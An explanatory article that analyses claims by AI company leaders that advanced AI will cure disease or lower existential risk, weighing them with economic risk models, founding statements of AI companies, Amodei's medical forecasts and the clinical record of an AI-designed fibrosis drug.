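# Claims by AI company leaders that advanced AI is needed to cure disease, fix the climate and lower other existential risks

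## The claims and the argument they are used to support

For years the leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have told the public that the technology will, or could, cure most diseases, help stop climate change and protect humanity from other catastrophes. Some investors and commentators go further and conclude that anyone who slows AI down causes deaths. Several of the company leaders also warn that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, so governments that take both messages seriously have to weigh the claimed benefits against the risks.

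Most of the speakers run frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI is also a frontier developer. Investors make similar promises. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, holds that AI can "make everything we care about better", the theme of the recorded conversation *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023). Andreessen is also an accelerationist, someone who thinks that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that restraint does net harm. He wrote in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023). Not everyone who is enthusiastic about AI is an accelerationist, and some heads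 of frontier developers are now asking for slower progress.

### Three kinds of promised good

In a clip that the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the AI race, played at the start of a 2026 podcast, Altman listed "climate change and curing cancer" together as examples of humanity's biggest challenges. These are different kinds of benefit. A cure for cancer would save individual patients, so its benefit can be measured in deaths avoided, out of almost ten million cancer deaths a year. Climate change affects the whole planet and can only be solved for everyone at once, so progress is measured in emissions and temperatures. Public statements often add a lower chance of human extinction, through the prevention of engineered pandemics or nuclear war. This benefit is a change in probability, and success would mean that no such catastrophe happens. *AI Research Considerations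 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, put this promise cautiously, saying that safe and powerful AI could in principle automate many of the measures that avert other catastrophes.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), describes such risks as ones that "threaten the entire future of humanity". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines an existential catastrophe as one from which humanity could not recover, which would include a permanent dystopia. Humanity did recover from the Black Death, which killed 200 million people, the equivalent of four billion today, by an estimate that the paper repeats. Cancer and heart disease kill many millions of people every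 year but do not make extinction more likely. Most diseases are therefore not existential risks, though an engineered pathogen might be.

A cure for cancer therefore cannot offset a chance of extinction from AI in the way that a lower chance of nuclear war could. If AI makes nuclear war less likely, we can subtract one probability of extinction from another. People reason this way when they hope that AI will end a "time of perils", a period of unusually high extinction risk. If AI cures cancer, someone has to make a moral judgment, which medical research cannot settle, about how many cured patients are worth how much extra chance that everyone dies.

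The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out what such a rate might look like. Jones imagined a planner who can switch on an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, at a one-time probability δ of killing everyone immediately. Let U stand for the welfare of everyone now and later, with the future discounted. The planner should accept as long as (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), so the highest risk worth taking is

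δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off, which economists express with a coefficient γ, and on whether the AI also makes people live longer. Jones compared a death rate that stays at 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, with one that falls to 0.5%, which gives 200 years.

| γ (higher: extra consumption loses its value sooner) | Highest acceptable extinction risk, death rate unchanged | Highest acceptable extinction risk, death rate halved |
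|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies very little risk, because people who already live comfortably gain little from consuming more. Similarly, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), more risk-averse planners tolerate almost no chance of immediate extinction, while less risk-averse planners tolerate a considerable one. Longer lives can justify more risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites collections of expert opinion for the view that AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction. At γ = 2, a planner who believed that figure would refuse an AI that brought only growth but accept one that also doubled the human lifespan. In this model, the planner's decision therefore depends on whether the medical promise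 is true.

Jones's model compares deaths from disease with extinction by treating the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. To an individual, each is a 10% chance of dying. Jones concedes that many people do not see the two as equal, and that this instinct could lower the cutoffs. The comparison also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, here those alive today, so the harm of extinction is the sum of their deaths. On an impersonal view, the harm also includes the loss of every later generation. Counting later generations can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. When Jones gave the future more weight in a version of the model with unlimited growth and γ at 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI left the death rate unchanged,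 but rose from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halved it, because later generations would also live longer.

### How strong the claims are

A speaker can say that advanced AI could help achieve a goal such as curing disease, that it will achieve that goal, or that it is needed to achieve it. The first two are benefit claims. The third is a need claim, which says that the goal will not be achieved, or not in time, without advanced AI.

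The claims that AI could help cure disease, that it will deliver a cure, and that it is needed for one require very different amounts of evidence. Existing tools support the claim that AI could help. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute and the guest on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, points to software that finds breast cancer in mammograms and software that predicts whether a new drug will be toxic. Claiming that AI will deliver a cure requires a forecast of how laboratories, clinical trials, regulators and hospitals will perform, as well as AI. Claiming that AI is needed also requires a forecast of what medicine would achieve without it.

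Listeners can easily overstate these claims. The podcast opened with clips of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, all of whom used the word "help"; Hassabis also said "one day maybe". The host, Tristan Harris, then summed up the promise as "Not help with cancer, not improve treatment, but cure cancer." Harris was criticizing the promise, but his summary made it stronger than the clips did. Company leaders do make bolder statements elsewhere, but readers have to check the wording of each one.

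The weakest grade is also compatible with wanting to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which begins by saying that AI "could help create a dramatically better future" and that this outcome is not guaranteed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI research.

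### The argument in full

To get from a promised cure to a case against slowing AI takes four premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring the good.
2. The good would not come, or not as soon, without advanced AI.
3. Slowing AI delays the good.
4. The loss from the delay exceeds the AI risk that the delay would remove.

So governments and companies should not slow AI.

Premise 1 is a benefit claim in its "will deliver" form. Weakening it to "could" leaves the argument standing but reduces the loss in premise 4. If AI has a one in four chance of producing a cure, the expected loss from delay is a quarter as large. Premise 2 is the need claim. Javorsky rejects it for cancer, arguing that specialized tools, better data and reform of the medical system would save lives sooner than a race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Premise 3 differs from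 premise 2 because it depends on the kind of slowdown. A rule that held back only the largest general models might not affect specialized drug-design software.

People who want restraint often grant premise 3. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, and lists as one cost that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks the industry to slow down but also writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits".

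The dispute is mostly about premise 4. As a rough calculation, suppose that AI would end all cancer deaths and that a slowdown postpones this by one year. About ten million people would die because of the delay, while extinction would kill about eight billion. If we count only people now living, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. A thirty-year delay would have to lower it by almost four percentage points. These figures favour premise 1 because they assume a complete cure that reaches everyone at once. They also leave out other diseases and all future generations.

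The amount of risk a delay would remove is harder to estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues trace catastrophic AI risk to malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organizations and AI systems that escape human control, and extra time may reduce some of these risks more than others. Amodei believes that even a year or two spent making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the danger. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that getting the risk very low would require many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

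People also disagree about whether a pause would end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) expects a pause to drive away investment and perhaps end the opportunity permanently, and argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. If a pause became permanent, the loss in premise 4 would be all of the benefits rather than a few years of them. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent halt is unlikely because people will not forget about the technology if it is so valuable. Grace also thinks stopping too much would do far less harm than stopping too little. Neither post offers much evidence on how long a pause would last, though its length could change the size of the loss many times over.

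*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the argument. It adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Bostrom writes that without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day and humanity remains exposed to other existential risks that AI might reduce. A simple model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching would therefore raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, x would have to be below one in three.

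These results, like the cutoffs in Jones's table, assume a choice between developing advanced AI now and never developing it, but premise 4 is about whether to develop it now or later. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research advances, the best choice under many settings of the model is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. So even Bostrom does not conclude that nobody should slow AI.

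Most of the public statements contain far less than this. A company leader who says that AI may cure cancer has asserted only premise 1, often in its weaker form. Other people add the rest. Harris spelled out the inference in order to attack it: if AI really can cure cancer, whoever wants to slow it down "is essentially letting people die". Harris says accelerationists speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved. Harris also recalled that, around the time of a US Senate forum on AI, people with cancer in the family would say "But it could cure cancer", and that this hope outweighed any reason to slow down. This is one critic's memory of a few conversations, so it is evidence that some listeners make this inference, but not of how many do.

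Amodei's position shows why the missing premises matter. He says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants to slow frontier development. In a second essay, which Lifland quotes, he gives AI's "great benefits" as one of several reasons to reject a complete stop, but he doesn't treat them as a reason against slowing down.

### Three tests for a claim

How strongly a claim supports this argument depends on whether it is specific, falsifiable and relevant to a decision. A hypothetical medicine shows how these three properties differ.

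A claim is specific if it states the benefit, the amount and the date precisely enough that two strangers would agree on whether it came true. For example, "Within twelve weeks this tablet will lower your systolic blood pressure by ten points."

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong. "Nobody who takes this tablet will ever have a stroke" is falsifiable because a single stroke in someone who had taken it would disprove it. No number of strokes would disprove a promise that the tablet may one day help against them.

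A claim is decision-relevant if its truth or falsehood would change what someone should do. Suppose a patient must choose between taking a risky drug now and waiting six months for a safer version. The claim that their tumor will be untreatable by then is decision-relevant. Accurate praise for what the drug can do would not help them choose if both versions do it equally well.

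## How AI companies' founding statements justified building the technology

Founders of AI companies have given two main reasons for building a technology that many of them consider dangerous: the benefits are large, and someone else will build it anyway. They often give both reasons together, but the two support different conclusions.

The argument from benefits compares a world with advanced AI to a world without it. If it succeeds, somebody should build AI, though not necessarily the company making the argument. The argument from rivals compares a world in which that company builds AI alongside its competitors to a world in which only the competitors do. Suppose the competitors alone would create a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a careful newcomer would reduce it to 8%. Patients get their cures in both worlds, so the reason for the newcomer to join is the two-point reduction in risk. If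 the newcomer instead makes everyone hurry and the chance rises to 12%, the cures come a little sooner, but the founders have made the world more dangerous even if their own models are safe. People can accept the argument from rivals and still wish that nobody were building advanced AI yet.

### From DeepMind's motto to OpenAI's Charter

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010. McDowell (2026) reports that in a talk at Stanford in 2026, he recalled pitching investors a plan of "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". Solving intelligence meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He says he specifically had science and medicine in mind when he said "everything else". Earlier reports confirm the motto but not that explanation. IBTimes UK quoted Hassabis using the motto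 and comparing the effort to the Apollo programme after Google bought the company in 2014, and The Times Magazine later gave it as DeepMind's mission.

DeepMind's motto refers to an unlimited benefit but not to any risk, rival or promise. The Apollo comparison comes closest to explaining why a company should do the work, since DeepMind had gathered over a hundred researchers around a single goal. Hassabis also cited curiosity, telling the Stanford audience that he would have worked on AI at a university if the company had failed, because nothing seemed more fascinating to spend a life on.

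When OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit co-chaired by Altman and Musk, its founders wrote about benefit and harm together. The announcement called it "hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society" and equally hard to imagine the damage if people built or used it incorrectly (OpenAI, 2015). It named no disease and no date. The founders argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". By writing "when", they took it for granted that somebody would build the technology, and they argued for having such an institution ahead of its rivals. Their promises were modest: they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

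One sentence of that announcement has since changed. The version on OpenAI's website now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text on launch day with the ending "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording. The current version omits "safely", the only word in the sentence that limited how widely OpenAI meant to share AI. The edit may only have been meant to fix an awkward phrase, but anyone who quotes a founding statement from a company's own website may be quoting a later version.

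In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and made it the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter still described the benefits in general terms, but it was more specific about the risks. OpenAI feared a race late in AGI's development that left no time for safety precautions, as well as uses of AI that harm humanity or concentrate power. It justified building AGI itself by saying that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's impact on society.

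The Charter also contains the strongest promise in any of these founding texts, which is that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. Typically this would happen once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is consistent with the argument from rivals, since a company that builds AI only because others would build it badly has no reason to continue once a safe rival is ahead. But OpenAI did not say who would judge the rival's values or estimate its chances, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

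A year later OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a company whose investors could earn a limited return, up to 100 times their money in the first round. OpenAI (2019) said it was excited that AGI might "help solve planetary-scale problems in areas where humanity is failing" and where no solution was obvious. This comes closer to claiming that AGI is needed than the 2015 announcement or the Charter did, since a problem with no other obvious solution might well require AGI. OpenAI also expected better healthcare, education and scientific research. It listed three dangers: machines pursuing wrongly specified goals, malicious people subverting AI systems, and an out-of-control economy that grows without improving anyone's life.

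The 2019 announcement relies mainly on the argument from benefits. It mentions rivals only as a reason to avoid racing, and it repeats that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors then received nothing. This promise had some legal force, because investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial stakes, and only board members without such stakes could vote when the two conflicted. OpenAI's later essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* described both the Charter's clause and the cap on returns as protections against racing and reckless deployment.

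### Builders who would have preferred to wait

Anthropic's launch announcement of May 2021 gives little indication of why its founders thought the world needed another AI company. Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million for research into large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Amodei said that the company would make AI more capable and reliable and then deploy it "in a way that benefits people". The announcement mentions no disease, particular catastrophe or rival, and it makes no binding promise.

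Anthropic explained its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two years after its founding. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and models improved predictably as it grew. Anthropic therefore thought AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within about a decade. Nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe, and competition could lead companies or nations to deploy them anyway. The company wrote that it "might prefer it if AI progress slowed", so that the transition took centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcome it expected.

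Benefits play a small part in this case. Anthropic compared AI's likely impact to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and noted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was already speeding up biology, but it did not promise cures. The case rests mainly on the argument from rivals, supported by the premise that safety research requires the most capable models. Anthropic argued that some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It added that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow, and that only large models can provide convincing evidence that large models are dangerous. OpenAI similarly wrote in its later essay that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

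If this premise is right, safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not necessarily a company of their own, since existing developers could in principle give them that access. Anthropic's answer was that the work requires an institution that can handle large models and puts safety first. The case for founding Anthropic therefore depends on the judgment that existing companies did not meet both requirements, which the document leaves mostly unstated.

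Anthropic admitted that its research might speed up the dangerous technology it was studying. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Holding Claude back was a real sacrifice, but the later release shows how pointing to rivals weakens restraint over time. Once similar models are available, every company can reason that one more release adds little danger. The founders had also helped bring about the progress they predicted. By Anthropic's account, members of its future founding team had worked out the laws linking computing power to performance and led the training of GPT-3, one of the first modern language models.

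Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organization evaluate its models. If safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, it said it would warn the world of the danger. If the problem was slightly less hopeless, it might support halting AI progress while safety research caught up.

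Musk put the argument from rivals more bluntly when he launched xAI in July 2023. In an online discussion that day, he said that he would "press pause" on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*). The company's website gave its goal as to "understand the true nature of the universe", according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk’s new AI company aims to ‘understand the universe’* (2023). *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) also quotes this phrase, which promises a benefit to human knowledge but does not mention curing disease.

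Musk thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, though he said the chance of a bad one was "not 0%". His safety plan was to make the AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He reasoned that it would favor people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". This is a weak guarantee, since scientists can find laboratory mice interesting and still experiment on them. It is also only a prediction about how the AI would behave and places no obligation on xAI.

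### Haste without a promise of cures

Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Ilya Sutskever and others launched in June 2024, named no benefit that would justify building the technology. On its website, the company calls building safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time". It plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but offers no way for outsiders to check this. It exists to concentrate on one product. In a passage of its launch text quoted in the blog post *Safe Superintelligence Inc* (2024), the company adds that its business model would insulate the work from "short-term commercial pressures".

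Sutskever had been OpenAI's first research director, Musk had been its co-chair, and Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 there. In 2015, they or their colleagues had hoped for one leading institution that would put everyone's interests first. By 2024, OpenAI's former leaders and staff had started three more companies, and each could point to the others as proof that someone else would build AI. Anyone who founds a company because rivals will build AI anyway strengthens that argument for the next founder. This does not refute the argument, because Google would presumably have continued whatever these founders did.

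Meta's July 2025 statement fits even less well with the idea that companies build AI to cure disease. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes the aim as freeing people from drudgery. Zuckerberg expected discoveries that "aren't imaginable today", but *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'* (Jackson, 2025) notes that he considered the effect on individuals more meaningful than the abundance AI might produce.

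Zuckerberg (2025), in *Personal Superintelligence*, argued that the matter was urgent because the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence gives individuals more power over their own lives or becomes "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". His argument relies on unnamed people who might choose the second path, much as other founding texts relied on careless rivals. He presented Meta as qualified because it had money, expertise and the ability to reach billions of users. On safety, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", meaning which models it lets anyone download and modify, but this is not a commitment anyone could enforce. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, read it as a possible retreat from Meta's earlier openness.

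### What OpenAI kept and what it dropped

OpenAI's mission has survived almost word for word. After the company restructured in October 2025, *Our structure* still described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's commercial arm is now a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders as well as make money. But *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reports that investors' returns are no longer capped. OpenAI had once presented the cap as a protection against reckless deployment.

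After OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer rival, which its Charter had promised to assist. In a blog post that month, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the answer was to share the technology widely so that no one has the ring. This is closer to OpenAI's 2015 announcement than to its 2018 remedy for a dangerous race, which was for developers to join forces behind one careful project. The new principles also promise "universal prosperity", and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift in emphasis from long-term safety to economic benefits.

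### Did hopes turn into reasons to hurry?

According to a common account, AI companies first presented the technology's benefits as a distant hope and later as a reason to develop it faster. If their founding texts followed this pattern, the later ones would describe more specific benefits, express more urgency, and give those benefits as the reason for it.

| Founding text | Most specific benefit | Position on speed or timing |
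|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's motto, 2010 | Solving "everything else" | None |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Hard to fathom | Arrival of human-level AI hard to predict |
| OpenAI, 2018 | AGI that benefits everyone | Fear of a race without time for safety |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Planetary-scale problems; healthcare | Growing faster than planned, to get more computing power |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Systems that benefit people | None |
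| Anthropic, 2023 | Faster progress in biology | Slower might be better |
| Musk on xAI, 2023 | Understanding the universe | Would pause if it were realistic |
| Safe Superintelligence Inc., 2024 | None | As fast as possible, with safety ahead |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Personal empowerment | This decade is likely to be decisive |

The table gives little support to the common account. OpenAI sped up in 2019 because it had learned how much computing power the best systems needed. Zuckerberg felt urgency because of a contest over what kind of superintelligence people would get, and Safe Superintelligence wanted to move fast but didn't mention a benefit. None of these founders argued that people would die if AI were delayed. But mission statements are short, and founders write them partly to attract staff and investors, so a leader may well have made that argument elsewhere.

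Official wording has sometimes become more cautious, too. DeepMind's motto was to use intelligence to solve everything else. Google DeepMind now says on its website that it is working to ensure that AI "helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity". On the scale set out earlier, the company has moved from saying that AI will deliver a benefit to saying that it could help. xAI's goal has become more practical over the same years. The company, now called SpaceXAI, describes its mission as building tools that help researchers solve complex problems and develop new technologies.

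The common account fits the leaders' recent statements better. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis puts curing disease first among the benefits he hopes for, followed by help with energy, climate and the environment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says he entered AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way to speed up medical research. That may accurately describe his motives, but Anthropic did not give it in 2021 or 2023 as a reason for the company's existence.

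AI companies were late to cite national rivalry as a reason to build the technology. OpenAI named no country in 2015, 2018 or 2019, and in 2023 Anthropic wrote only in general terms about nations deploying untrustworthy AI in a race and about shifts in international power. Much of the discussion on the day xAI launched was about China, but Musk thought the Chinese government would be open to an international framework for AI. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who took part, doubted that concern about superintelligence would be enough to slow China's work. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, but he gave the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first as a reason not to stop, ahead of AI's benefits.

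## The claim that AI will cure most diseases

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay estimating what AI could do for medicine if everything went well. It makes a detailed case that AI could cure diseases, with the reasoning that short public statements leave out. Anthropic's founders had not promised cures when they started the company three years earlier.

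### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei bases his argument on what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory work, and could spend days or weeks on a task without help. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it might exist as early as 2026, but his forecast covers the five to ten years after it arrives.

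Amodei asks how much greater intelligence would speed up each kind of work, rather than multiplying the number of AI copies by their speed. Economists similarly ask how much one more worker adds to a factory's output. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from extra geniuses, just as an air force short of planes gains little from extra pilots.

Amodei thinks the gain would be large in biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are methods for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. If powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biologists would get 50 to 100 years' worth of them in five to ten years. He believes most other advances in medicine would follow.

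He calls the tenfold figure a guess and supports it with the history of discoveries. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. The successful projects were often small and had little support. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

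This history shows that talent matters, but not how much. Scientists who make one great discovery also attract better students and more money, so their later successes partly reflect those resources. CRISPR is also an idea that worked, and nobody knows how many ideas that looked equally promising in the 1980s would have led nowhere. AI systems doing research would have to spend laboratory time on those too.

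Amodei expects a compressed century to bring prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most genetic disease and mental illness, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a doubled human lifespan. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. If that trend continued, the death rate would be 36% of today's after 50 years and 13% after a century, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years. Compressing a century of ordinary progress into a decade would therefore fall short of his forecast for cancer.

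### The limits Amodei accepts

Amodei lists several things that more intelligence cannot easily speed up, and has an answer to each.

| Limit | In biology | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments take time | Animal studies can take months, and human studies years or decades | Run many at once and learn more from each |
| Good data are scarce | Measurements of proteins are noisy and often do not show which cells they came from | Invent better instruments |
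| Living things are complex | Researchers struggle to isolate the effect of one part of human metabolism | Use precise tools, as CRISPR does for genes |
| Institutions are slow | Clinical trials involve bureaucracy and legal requirements | Drugs that work very well win approval faster |

Because of these limits, he expects discovery to go ten times faster rather than a hundred. Some experiments have to follow others, and a century of progress in one year would require almost everything to work the first time.

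Amodei's forecast depends most on his reply about clinical trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a huge study to distinguish the effect from chance. When something works very well, approval can be much quicker. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He therefore allows about a year from start to finish for a very effective drug, which leaves time for "a few tries" within the decade.

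COVID vaccines were unusually quick to test, however, because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could see within months which volunteers fell ill. Alzheimer's develops over many years, and researchers cannot show that even a perfect preventive drug works until people not taking it begin to get the disease.

### Hassabis and the end of disease

Hassabis has given a similar date but offered less argument for it. On *60 Minutes* in April 2025, he said that "one day maybe" AI could help cure all disease. When the interviewer asked whether he meant the end of disease, he replied that this was within reach, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not" (Pearlman, 2026, *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*).

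His main reason is speed. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Hassabis expects AI to cut drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks and cites AlphaFold as a sign of what is possible. But a decade is closer to the time a drug takes to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy, and discovery is only the first part of that process.

Amodei's recent statements are as bold as Hassabis's. In August 2026 he wrote that curing most human disease would be possible in "~5-10 years", and in a November video he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He was more careful after Anthropic's stock market debut later that month, saying that "all we have are early results" and that trials would still take time, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*.

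### One drug from target to approval

Drug development usually begins with a target, often a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that blocks or changes the target, then test it in cells and animals. In Phase 1 trials, doctors give the drug to a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, to see whether it is safe. In Phase 2 they look for signs of benefit in patients, and in Phase 3 they test the drug in a larger group, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. Regulators then review the results.

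Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, says developing a new drug takes 12 years on average, including four years of discovery before any human trial. His figures come from a Chinese news report, *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026). Human testing takes about seven years, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

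Most drugs fail in human trials. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, studied trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that 52% of the drugs that entered Phase 1 got through it, as did 29% in Phase 2, 58% in Phase 3 and 91% in the final review. Multiplying these rates gives an 8% chance that a drug entering human trials reaches the market, which is also Narasimhan's figure.

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further in development than any other drug created with generative AI. The disease scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Most of the dates in the table come from *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). Dates from 2028 onwards are the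 company's plans.

| Stage | Rentosertib | Share of all drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate drug | From the end of 2019, about 18 months | |
| Phase 1 | 78 healthy volunteers in one of the trials | 52% |
| Phase 2a | 71 patients for 12 weeks, June 2023 to August 2024 | 29% (all of Phase 2) |
| Phase 3 | 320 patients for 52 weeks, September 2026 to December 2029 | 58% |
| Application and review | March to September 2030 | 91% |

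*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that getting from the target to a candidate drug took 18 months. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time at three to five years. If four years is normal, AI saved two and a half years in a process that would otherwise have taken about 13. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, says that AI speeds up the work up to a candidate drug, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

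Even the figure of two and a half years is uncertain. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about rentosertib's speed and cost because the figures come from the industry. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, critics of an earlier AI-designed molecule objected that its widely quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model.

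### What the early trials found

The Phase 2a trial tested whether rentosertib was safe and whether it helped patients' lungs. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes how doctors in China gave 54 patients the drug on one of three schedules and 17 a placebo, then measured how much air each could force out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL on average, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 mL. *TechBio 3.0* gives about 80 mL as the smallest change that matters to patients. The two established drugs slow the decline in lung function but do not reverse it, so a lasting gain would be an advance.

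These averages come from very small groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the patients taking 60 mg once a day and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo group. The difference between the groups is 118.7 mL, and a rough calculation from the two intervals puts it between about −10 and 250 mL, a range that just includes no effect. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and well tolerated but mentions rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium. The result justified a larger trial but did not show that the drug works.

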